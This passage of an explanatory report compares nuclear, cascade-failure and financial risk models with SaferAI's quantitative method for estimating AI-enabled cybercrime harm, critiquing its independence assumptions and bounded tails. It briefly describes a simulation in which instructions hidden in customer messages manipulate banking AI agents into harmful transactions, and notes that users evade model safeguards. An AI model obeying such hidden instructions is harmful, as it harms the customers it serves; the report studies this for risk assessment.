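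β is hard to estimate. In this example, a shared failure happens once in 1,000 attempts, so even a plant that tests its generators weekly would wait about 19 years to see one. Engineers without good data often assume around 10%. Most recorded shared failures have ordinary causes, such as poor maintenance or a bad batch of parts, so engineers can learn little from them about a rare disaster.

### Fukushima

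On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Bartel notes that emergency power came on as planned and failed only when the tsunami arrived. The plant's owner had prepared for water about 6 metres high, but it rose to about 14 metres and flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. The cores of all three reactors that had been running melted.

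If an analyst had modelled each reactor as having two generators with the failure rates above, each reactor would have had a 1 in 925 chance of losing both when it needed them. Assuming that the three reactors' failures were independent would put the chance of all three losing power at about 1 in 790 million. Once a 14-metre wave reached the plant, the chance was close to one. The analyst needed to know how often such a wave comes, which could not be learned from testing generators.

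The earthquake also caused both of the failures required by the fault tree's AND gate, since it cut off the grid and set off the wave that flooded the generators.

WASH-1400 had listed a total loss of alternating current among the important accidents, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. But the study rated floods and tidal waves, the kind of event that later caused such a loss in Japan, as small contributors to the risk. It covered American plants, so this was not a failed forecast about Japan. PRA can handle such causes. By 1990, the NRC had published a study of five plants that included earthquakes and flooding.

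### Did reactors melt down more often than predicted?

By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, we would expect 0.7 core melts in that time. Five occurred: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

People disagree about how to count core meltdowns. Counting each of the five melted cores gives a rate of one in 2,900 reactor-years, while counting them as three accidents gives one in 4,800. Leaving out Chernobyl, which had a very different design from the reactors in WASH-1400, leaves two accidents and a rate of roughly one in 7,000. Adding partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

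WASH-1400's figure was a rate per reactor, so the three Fukushima cores count as three. Because one wave melted them all, they provide little more evidence about the underlying rate than a single melted core would. If the true rate of independent accidents were one in 20,000, the chance of seeing three or more by 2011 would be about 4%, which casts doubt on that rate but doesn't rule it out.

The NRC study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in each direction. For core melts, the upper end is one in 4,000. Both accident counts fall within this range, but the count of cores does not. The study also warned against using its results beyond about five years, because its authors expected reactors to become safer. If reactors did become safer, the later record makes the original estimate look worse.

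Depending on the count, WASH-1400's estimate was too optimistic for the world's reactors by a factor of roughly three to seven. That is a serious error for a safety estimate, but far smaller than the error in the 1960s estimates. Even the most pessimistic of those implied less than one chance in 6,000 of a single catastrophic accident by 2011.

### The arithmetic of spreading

The beta factor describes parts that fail together because of something else. To describe a cascade, an analyst needs to know how many further failures each failure causes. Call the average R. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

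1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. An analyst who estimates R at 0.9 when it is really 0.99 underestimates R by 9% and the total by a factor of ten.

Records of small incidents do little to prevent this mistake. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard curve for counts of chance events. When R is 0.95, 53% of cascades stop after one or two failures, compared with 51% when R is 0.99. The two systems would look almost the same in everyday operation, but the average cascade is five times as large in the second.

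When R is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the one before. In a real system, the cascade grows until somebody stops it or few parts are left to break. But many cascades still die out early by chance, about 82% of them when R is 1.1. A plant or grid could therefore survive several initial failures and still be in a state where the next one destroys most of it.

A single R is also a simplification, because the value changes with the strain on the system. An R measured on quiet days is a poor guide to how failures spread on a heavily loaded evening. In the earlier example of five power lines, the first trip causes no others when each line carries 75 megawatts, but it causes four more when each carries 85.

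The North American blackout records discussed earlier are poor evidence of how close a grid is to the threshold, where R is exactly 1. At the threshold, the chance of a cascade larger than n is proportional to 1/√n, a power law with an exponent of 0.5, so a cascade larger than 4n is half as likely as one larger than n. Estimates of the exponent in the blackout records fall on both sides of 1, and city sizes could produce the same pattern.

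### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need power. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes how the failure of one power station could shut down communication servers, which would shut down more stations, until more than half the system had failed.

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out mathematically how failures spread between two networks with random links. Each node, such as a power station or a computer, depends on one node in the other network. A node keeps working only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network. The researchers remove some nodes at random, then the partners of every failed node, then any nodes this cuts off, and repeat the last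 two steps until nothing more fails.

If nodes have four links on average, a single network keeps a connected core until it loses 75% of its nodes, and the core shrinks gradually. Two interdependent networks collapse after losing about 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to practically zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also finds that isolated networks decline gradually while interdependent ones collapse abruptly.

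The equations also show that a cascade can slow down before it destroys the whole system. If 40% of the nodes fail at the start, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. An observer might conclude from the smaller losses in the last two steps that the system was settling down, but the losses eventually speed up again until no nodes work.

A single network withstands random failures better if it has a few hubs with many links, because a random failure will probably miss them. But hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. An engineer who strengthened each network separately by adding hubs could therefore make the pair more fragile.

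### Have these models predicted real cascades?

The interdependent-network model has not been very useful for forecasting. Buldyrev and colleagues found excellent agreement between their formulas and computer simulations, but the simulations used the same artificial networks as the formulas. The agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show that any real grid would collapse at 39%.

Real networks also differ from the model in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. Engineers don't connect power stations at random, and some stations can run for a time without their usual communications. Operators can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. But the model leaves out overloaded lines and the kind of voltage rise that disconnected generators in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

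PRA has a better record because its users supply the details of a particular plant. It has been more successful at identifying weak points, such as small leaks and the loss of all power, than at estimating how often they will lead to disaster. A grid operator could similarly use the network models to decide which stations most need backup communications. Estimating the chance of a national blackout would still require data on how that grid's equipment and operators behave under stress.

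## How do quantitative AI risk models arrive at a number?

Researchers who model AI risk often start from a harm that already exists, such as cybercrime, and ask experts how much AI would add to it. They do this because they have few records like those of reactor engineers, who could start with parts whose failures were common enough to count.

SaferAI, the non-profit where Touzet and several of her co-authors work, made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

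### Why estimate harm as well as capability?

In 2025, Murray and colleagues described AI companies' safety frameworks as mostly setting thresholds for what a model can do. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards. But a capability threshold alone isn't enough to work out how much harm the model would cause or how much the safeguards would prevent, because both also depend on who would misuse the model, whom they would attack and how well the victims could defend themselves.

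American aviation regulators instead limit how often a disaster may happen. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. A regulator setting a similar limit for AI would need an estimate of harm to compare with it.

Murray and colleagues also cite the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which they say emphasises modelling potential harms. They list its systemic risks as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They designed their method for all of these but have tested it in depth only on cyber offence. They do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

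Numbers also make a model easier to refute. If modellers predict that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten and the damage stays flat, they have probably made a mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test.

### Ransomware without AI

The first step is to choose scenarios. SaferAI's modellers combined types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of possible scenarios and kept nine, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI would probably make easier. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

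In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks businesses with roughly 75 to 250 employees. The group steals a company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The second step is to break the annual harm into factors:

Annual harm = number of groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success.

This is a probability decomposition, an estimate made by splitting a harmful outcome into steps or factors, giving each a number and combining the numbers. In the third step, the modellers estimated each factor assuming attackers get no real help from AI.

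| Factor | Most likely value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | An assumed 700 ransomware gangs, narrowed by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | Nine steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | About $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs |

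Multiplying the factors gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year.

Several of these inputs are uncertain. To get from 700 gangs to ten groups, the modellers assumed that about 200 gangs are the right size, that 40% of those attack businesses like these, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those gain access in the way the scenario requires. The result ranged from one group under less generous assumptions to 40 under more generous ones.

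The number of attempts was even harder to estimate, because criminals don't publish their failures. The estimate of 150 is based on how many attacks a team of ten could manage, the 350 on reports of successful attacks, and the 400 on how often a gang might need to get paid to stay motivated. The modellers chose 200, which implies about 13 successes per group each year. The reports suggest three or four successes per person, or about 35 for a group of ten, which would raise the annual damage to about $280 million.

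The lower figure fits total ransom payments better, though. If the modellers' other assumptions hold and all ransomware criminals earn similar amounts, 13 successes per group implies about $600 million in ransom payments worldwide each year, and 35 implies about $1.7 billion. One estimate of actual payments in 2024 was $813 million. The baseline is therefore probably the right order of magnitude, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

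The modellers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They replaced three of a model's twelve probabilities with false numbers and reasoning, then gave him the model and warned him that some values might be wrong. He objected to all three. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. So a reviewer can catch a large error and still disagree with the original estimate by ten percentage points.

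Differences of that size compound when a model multiplies the probabilities of nine steps. Raising each probability by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, would more than double the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

### What does a test score mean for a criminal?

The fourth step is to choose evidence about what AI can do. The modellers looked at about two dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The modellers assigned one of these benchmarks to each factor that AI might change and ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty.

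In the fifth step, experts translate test results into uplift, the increase in an attacker's reach, speed or success that comes from using AI. For a given task, an expert imagines an AI system that can solve it reliably (more than nine times out of ten) but can't reliably solve anything harder. The expert then estimates how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of an attack with the system's help, or how many groups would attempt such attacks. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links test scores to each factor.

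For each point on the curve, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. The ransomware scenario had ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 such estimates in each of two rounds.

Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the modellers approached agreed to take part. Because the process was so slow, these experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the modellers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different specialists, such as a threat analyst and a malware researcher. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

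Translating test scores into estimates of crime is the least secure part of the method. Murray and colleagues based their estimates of ransom payment size on Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, though they acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal for phishing. In such cases, experts are really judging how capable an AI system would be in general if it could solve a certain puzzle.

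Murray and colleagues argue that people find narrow questions easier than looking at an AI system and estimating how much damage it will do, and that a detailed model shows which step matters most and where experts disagree. But they acknowledge that a detailed model will leave out some ways an attack could succeed, which an expert answering a broad question might allow for without listing them. Experts answering narrow questions may also imagine different attacks, so that their combined answer describes no attack that could actually happen.

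### Combining the guesses

The sixth step uses Monte Carlo sampling, which calculates the result many times with randomly chosen inputs. A computer fits a curve to each expert's range for each factor. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual harm. Repeating this 100,000 times gives a probability for each level of harm, based on what the experts believe.

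The average of these results can be well above the product of the best guesses. For quantities such as the number of groups, the modellers use a curve whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the lowest value is 1, the most likely value is 10 and the highest value is 40, the average is 13.5 groups. Applying the same formula to every factor in the ransomware baseline raises the annual damage from $102 million to about $160 million, even though the best guesses stay the same. The figure rises because most of the ranges for quantities extend further above the best guess than below it.

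The results also vary widely. For ransomware attackers using the best AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates ranged from about $9 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase, because the simulated experts judged AI to be already useful for researching victims and writing convincing emails. Estimated harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimates for the best AI of that time are out of date.

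Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped unskilled or skilled attackers more, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. Sometimes AI mainly attracted more attackers, and sometimes it mainly made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In two scenarios, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that 2025 AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Any such reduction seems unlikely to last, because attackers who found AI unhelpful could stop using it.

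Part of the fall came from the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Suppose the baseline range for the number of attacking groups is 1 to 40, with a best guess of 10 and an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average drops to 10 and the estimated harm falls by about a quarter, even though the best guess hasn't changed. The same effect may have hidden some of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

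The human experts expected AI to increase ransomware losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. Their estimates were also more skewed, and a small share of very high ones pulled the average above the 75th percentile.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the gaps compound. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were each 50% lower, the estimated harm would be one eighth as large.

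If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But their answers are not a reliable standard either. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the baseline without it, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Among the experts whose estimates were far from the group's average, some gave suitably wide ranges, while others seemed overconfident.

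Murray and colleagues therefore recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help people compare risks and decide which defences to strengthen first. The NRC reached a similar compromise over WASH-1400. Even comparisons need care, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the estimates more in some scenarios than in others.

### Broad bands instead of precise probabilities

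In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also adapted PRA, but they aimed to cover as many kinds of harm as possible, even if that meant analysing each one less closely. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their assessors go through a long list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They also consider how items on the list could combine, and how a harm could grow as it spreads through society. SaferAI's ransomware model doesn't include that growth, since it adds up the damage to each victim.

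The assessors then put the likelihood and severity of each harm into bands that cover orders of magnitude, because historical data are too scarce to support precise probabilities. As Murray and colleagues summarise the approach, it has ten levels of risk and estimates likelihood from three factors:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, so the formula itself doesn't assume independence. But multiplying the factors also multiplies their uncertainty. If an assessor can only place each factor between 1% and 10%, the answer lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The assessor can use a range that wide to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to tell whether a safeguard has halved the risk.

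SaferAI's more detailed method may not be much more precise. The top of its range for ransomware is also more than 100 times the bottom, even though cybercrime has far better records than most of the harms on Wisakanto and colleagues' list. The method's advantage is that a critic can find a particular input, such as the 200 attempts a year, and replace it.

A third approach measures the resources an attack takes instead of its probability. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used records of more than 12,000 incidents to identify the steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This avoids guessing how often an attack will succeed, but it doesn't by itself give a figure for annual harm.

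### From a test result to the risk of an epidemic

Biological weapons are harder to model because there are so few attacks to learn from. In another 2025 report, Luca Righetti started from a hypothetical test result and worked out what it would imply for the risk of bioterrorism. Murray and colleagues give an example of the kind of question he asked: if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, how much more likely would a lone terrorist be to cause an epidemic?

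This approach lets researchers measure part of the answer in a controlled trial, by giving some participants access to AI and comparing them with others without it. It also lets a company know in advance what a given test result would mean, before anyone has a reason to argue that the result is harmless.

But a trial can't measure how many people would want to cause an epidemic. Suppose, for illustration, that AI gives 100,000 more people the ability to cause one. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, the added risk is about one in 10,000 a year. If each has a one-in-ten-million chance, it is about one in 100. The trial result would be the same in both cases. The absence of large attacks in recent years puts a rough ceiling on the risk without AI, but it is weaker evidence about people who have so far lacked the ability to try.

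SaferAI has started applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and plans to move on to loss of control, which will require a larger change to the method. The modellers could start the ransomware scenario from attacks that criminals were already carrying out without AI, but there is no such baseline for humans losing control of an AI system.

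## Which assumptions of the older models do AI risk models repeat?

One strength SaferAI's cyber models share with DICE is that a reader can find and question each assumption. That is rare in work on catastrophic AI risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers there usually express deep uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. Murray and colleagues put their assumptions into equations and footnotes, and they acknowledge most of the weaknesses themselves.

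Eight of their simplifications have counterparts in the older models.

| Assumption in the cyber models | Closest older counterpart | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every quantity has a maximum | Bell curves in bank risk models | Too low |
| Nobody succeeds by an unlisted route | Sabotage left out of WASH-1400 | Too low |
| The number of attackers and their chance of success vary separately | Repackaged mortgage pools treated as unrelated | Too low |
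| Alternative routes work or fail independently | Independent mortgage defaults | Slightly too high |
| Defences do not respond to AI | Climate studies that miss adaptation | Usually too high |
| Harm counts only within one year | One-day VaR | Too low if harm builds up |
| Harm cannot change its own causes | Copulas in which defaults do not lower house prices | Too low if harm feeds on itself |
| Past frequency helps decide which attacks to model | VaR based on recent prices | Too low |

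Some of the same researchers had already criticised such choices elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts who apply Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a leading framework for estimating the financial cost of cyber risk, often assume that factors are independent and that inputs have a maximum or a thin tail. They warn that this can understate extreme losses. SaferAI's cyber models contain versions of both assumptions.

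### When attackers, success and damage rise together

Murray and colleagues would expect an easier crime to attract more criminals. But they did not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds, because a network in which every factor depends on every other would be too computationally demanding.

Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to help criminals a little or a lot. If it helps a little, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. If it helps a lot, they make 900 attempts a year, 9% succeed, and each success does $9 million of damage.

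Damage is $1 million a year in the mild world and $729 million in the severe world, so the average is $365 million. Multiplying the average number of attempts (500), the average chance of success (5%) and the average damage per success ($5 million) gives only $125 million, about a third of that.

All three averages in the first calculation are correct. The mistake is to multiply them, which works only if the factors are uncorrelated. For any two factors X and Y,

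Average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

Here, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 25 successful attacks a year. The covariance adds 16, so the true average is 41. Damage per attack is also higher in the world with more successful attacks, which widens the gap.

Monte Carlo sampling doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a computer draws the three factors separately, most of its draws mix the two worlds, for example by combining 900 attempts with a 1% success rate. The average stays at $125 million however many draws the computer makes. It also estimates the chance of a $729 million year as one in eight, when it is really one in two.

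The error can also make an estimate too high. Gangs that launch more attacks may put less work into each one. If 900 attempts have a 1% success rate and cause $1 million of damage per success, while 100 attempts have a 9% success rate and cause $9 million, the true average is $45 million, and the $125 million figure is almost three times too high. But a more capable AI could plausibly make attacks faster, more likely to work and available to more people, so for AI the factors seem more likely to rise together.

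The cyber models capture part of this dependence because experts estimate each factor for a given level of AI capability. If the severe world differs from the other only in having better AI, the models already treat the two worlds separately. The remaining problem is uncertainty about how much an AI with a given test score would help criminals.

The computer also draws all the factors in each run from a single expert. If one expert believes in the mild world and another in the severe one, half the runs use the first expert's numbers and half use the second's, which gives the correct $365 million. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor before multiplying would have given $125 million.

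This doesn't help with a single expert's own uncertainty. An expert who thinks both worlds are equally likely might give a best guess of 500 attempts with a range of 100 to 900, and similarly wide ranges for the other factors. These ranges don't show that the expert's high values belong together, so the computer can't account for it.

Sampling one expert at a time also preserves less correlation when the experts agree. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, possibly because the five personas were too similar. The method therefore had less disagreement to preserve in the eight scenarios that used only simulated experts.

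### A simulation of AI agents in finance

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculated the effect of multiplying averages in a simulation. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. They started from a formula that banks use for loans:

Expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost × amount owed.

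One adapted risk model covers AI agents, which take actions such as moving money instead of only answering questions. The model calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the action reaches.

The simulation covers 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 points at which the agent could do something harmful. In 3% of sessions, an attack manipulates the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a customer's message. The chance of a financially harmful action at each point then rises from 0.4% to 18%, which raises the chance of at least one such action over the whole session from about 5% to 91%. The recoverable share of the harm falls from 85% to 25%, and the agent's actions reach 2.5 times as far.

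Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The true expected loss in the simulation was $1,775, or 2.12 times as much. One session in 1,000 lost more than about $373,000, which is 210 times the true expected loss. Attackers had manipulated 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers as illustrations and made the factors worsen together by design, so the 2.12 does not estimate the error for real AI agents. The simulation does show that a rare shared trigger can double the expected loss, since the three factors moved together in only 3% of sessions. A bank that tested its agent on a few dozen ordinary sessions might see no sign of the problem.

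### Where the comparison with the banks fails

The analysts who rated repackaged mortgage securities treated defaults in different pools as independent. SaferAI's modellers avoided the equivalent mistake for the steps of an attack by asking experts to estimate each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before.

Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that each step of a two-step attack works 50% of the time, and half have strong defences, so that each step works 10% of the time. Across all companies, each step works 30% of the time on average. Treating the steps as independent gives the attack a 9% chance of success. But if the first step works, the company probably has weak defences, which raises the chance of the second step working to 43%. The attack's actual chance of success is 13%, which an expert who follows the instructions carefully will reach.

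It is hard to know how many experts made that adjustment. The modellers also treated each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information. For example, an attacker who breaks in but leaves traces has completed the step but may be easier to catch later.

The modellers did assume independence where an attacker can try several routes to the same goal, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Here the assumption slightly overstates the risk. Suppose half of companies are weak and half are strong, and each of two routes works 50% of the time against weak companies and 10% against strong ones. Assuming independence gives a 51% chance that at least one route works. The true figure is 47%, because a company that resists one route is more likely to resist the other. If two routes shared a step, the modellers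 calculated that step only once.

The method can also represent common causes. A modeller who thinks an attacker's skill affects several steps can add skill to the network and make those steps depend on it. For correlations without a known cause, Murray and colleagues mention copulas, but they left them out of the cyber models for simplicity. This was reasonable, because they would have had to estimate how strongly the factors move together in extreme cases with almost no data, and the Gaussian copula's record with mortgages shows that such estimates can be badly wrong.

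### Extreme damage and unlisted attacks

The modellers described every uncertain input with a curve that has a minimum and a maximum, partly because such curves are flexible and partly because the limits rule out impossible values. Limits are clearly right for a probability, which can't exceed 100%. Damage has no natural maximum, so the modellers set the limits to fit each expert's range. But this gives any loss above the maximum a probability of zero, whereas a bell curve would give an enormous loss a tiny probability.

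These curves describe an expert's uncertainty about the average damage per attack, not how damage varies between attacks. A maximum would therefore matter little if experts had already included rare disasters in their averages. Murray and colleagues doubt that people can do this well by intuition. They think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and they write in their methods paper that they probably underestimate total risk where it does. They recommend modelling the tail separately.

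The missing amount could be large. Suppose one successful ransomware attack in 10,000 spreads far beyond its intended victim and costs $10 billion. That possibility adds $1 million to the average damage per attack, more than doubling the baseline of $0.8 million. At the baseline rate of 128 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 78 years on average. An expert who had studied every attack of this type for a decade would probably never have seen one.

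*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that asking experts may still be the only option for rare, severe risks with few records. It adds that researchers have not yet explored this method's limits for frontier AI in much depth.

The modellers also set the leak term to zero, so an attack can succeed only by a route they have listed. In a footnote, they acknowledge that leak terms are important and that their list is incomplete, but say they omitted them for simplicity. For common crimes, the omission makes little difference. If attackers had a 1% chance of succeeding by some unlisted route, the overall chance of success in the ransomware scenario would rise from 6.4% to 7.3%.

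Omitting a possible route to an attack matters much more for rare catastrophes. If the listed steps give an attack a one in 100,000 chance of success, an unlisted route with a one in 1,000 chance would account for about 99% of the total probability. The omission will therefore become more serious if SaferAI extends the method from cybercrime to biological weapons and loss of control.

The modellers can partly remedy this problem by leaving a step whole when splitting it would force them to list every way of completing it. They can then ask experts how often attackers complete the step by any means, so the estimate can include methods that nobody has written down.

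Murray and colleagues' choice of scenarios creates a similar gap. They favoured attacks that were already common, adding a few novel elements for variety. Experts had told them that AI might combine new attackers, targets and methods, for example if an AI agent used AI-driven worms against autonomous vehicles. They acknowledge the bias in their selection but argue that novel scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

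Novel attacks may be a small share of all attacks but could still account for a large share of expected loss. A 1% chance of a new kind of attack that costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion, roughly ten times the $102 million baseline for ransomware. Their share of the risk depends on how bad the worst of them could be, and records of past attacks provide little evidence about that.

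New kinds of attack are especially hard to model by multiplication. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and any percentage increase from AI would leave them at zero. The modellers would have to choose absolute numbers without any past attacks to base them on.

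Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying all the factors behind AI risk for the same reason: if any factor is zero, so is the result. For instance, an AI system with no direct access to outside tools would get a risk score of zero, even though people might act on its advice and cause harm. The objection applies only if a factor isn't necessary for the harm. Ransomware needs an attacker, so multiplying by the number of attackers is correct in that case.

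### Defences, time and feedback

Murray and colleagues estimated in detail how attackers might use AI but left out how defenders might respond, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This omission can make the estimates much too high. If better defences cut the chance of success at each of nine steps in an attack by a tenth, the whole attack would be about 61% less likely to succeed.

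They also assumed that criminals can fully use an AI system's dangerous abilities, though in practice a company's safeguards may block some requests. They left safeguards out because users could still get around those of even the most advanced models, but they expect the omission to matter more as safeguards improve.

In both respects, the cyber models resemble the statistical climate studies that overlook how people adapt over decades. Critics of DICE make the opposite complaint, that it lets the economy keep growing regardless of the damage. An AI risk model can make both mistakes at once if it treats defences as fixed, because it then leaves out both how they improve and how they wear down.

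Most of the damage in the ransomware baseline is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per attack. If AI led to ten times as many successful attacks, the companies that help victims recover would be overwhelmed, and recovery might cost twice as much. The average damage per attack would then rise by about 80%, in addition to the tenfold increase in attacks. Experts could allow for this in their damage estimates, but their instructions focus on how AI helps the attacker, for example by raising the ransom.

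The network can't represent this kind of feedback because influence runs in only one direction, from AI capability to attacks and then to damage. It can represent a simple chain of failures, but the damage can't change the number of attackers or the strength of the defences. The copula models of mortgage risk had the same limitation.

Murray and colleagues considered methods that represent change over time, such as Markov models, in which a system moves between states with given probabilities. They decided against these methods because the models have too many possible states and require numbers that researchers can rarely observe. They judged a static network appropriate because data were scarce and the horizon was one year.

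The one-year horizon is also their reason for favouring familiar scenarios, and it makes the neglect of feedback less serious, because many loops take longer than a year. For example, criminals can spend this year's ransom payments on next year's attacks. If every $100 million of damage led to another $30 million the following year, $9 million the year after, and so on, the total would eventually reach about $143 million, but a one-year model would count only the first $100 million.

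Feedback can also reduce harm. A wave of attacks may persuade companies to fix their software and police to pursue the gangs. So a longer horizon would not always give a higher estimate, and it would require more guesswork because data in this field can be out of date within a year. The short horizon is sensible for deciding which defences to strengthen now, but much less suitable for deciding whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because a company can't take them back when the year is over.

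One of the nine scenarios, in which criminals steal passwords and sell them to other criminals, contains a small cascade that crosses the boundary between models. Murray and colleagues modelled the thefts in detail, but much of the harm happens after the sale, when a buyer uses a password in another attack. They roughly estimated the harm from ransomware and left out the other uses. They suggest that future modellers could connect this model to the ransomware model, so that the output of one becomes an input to the other.

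### Expected losses add up, but extreme losses don't

Even though attacks can be related in all these ways, a modeller can add the expected losses from the nine scenarios without knowing how the scenarios depend on each other. The expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values, whether the parts are independent, strongly correlated or driven by a single cause.

Suppose each of nine scenarios has a 10% chance of a bad year that costs $1 billion, and otherwise costs nothing. Each has an expected loss of $100 million, so the total is $900 million whether the bad years are unrelated or always happen together.

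The chance of losing at least $5 billion in a year is about one in 1,100 if the scenarios are independent, but one in ten if the same cause produces all nine bad years. Knowing the correct expected loss for every scenario would not help an analyst tell these cases apart.

Nagaraj and Lee found the same contrast in fleets of 256 AI agents. They calculated that, to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level, a bank would need $153 per agent if the agents failed independently and $782 if they all ran on the same underlying AI model. The expected loss was only about $59 per agent. Good and bad results largely cancel out when agents fail independently, but many agents fail at the same time when they share a model, so adding more gives little protection.

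Dependence between scenarios therefore matters for some questions and not others. A government can estimate the average annual cost of AI-enabled crime by adding up the expected losses from each scenario, but a regulator that wants less than a 1% chance of damage above $5 billion has to know whether large losses from different scenarios tend to fall in the same year. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims like the regulator's, about the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

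Dependence between factors within a scenario affects even the expected loss, because the modellers multiply those factors together. In the two-worlds example, ignoring this dependence lowered the estimated loss by about two thirds.

Adding expected losses gives the right total only if each scenario's expected loss already includes the harm that other scenarios cause, so the addition rule doesn't justify leaving out cascades either. If stolen passwords lead to more ransomware attacks, an analyst must count those attacks exactly once. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the problems of omission and double counting for larger AI risks. For example, commercial competition could weaken safeguards and make deliberate misuse easier, so an analyst who estimated the two risks separately could miss some of the harm or count it twice.

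### One measurement error could bias every scenario

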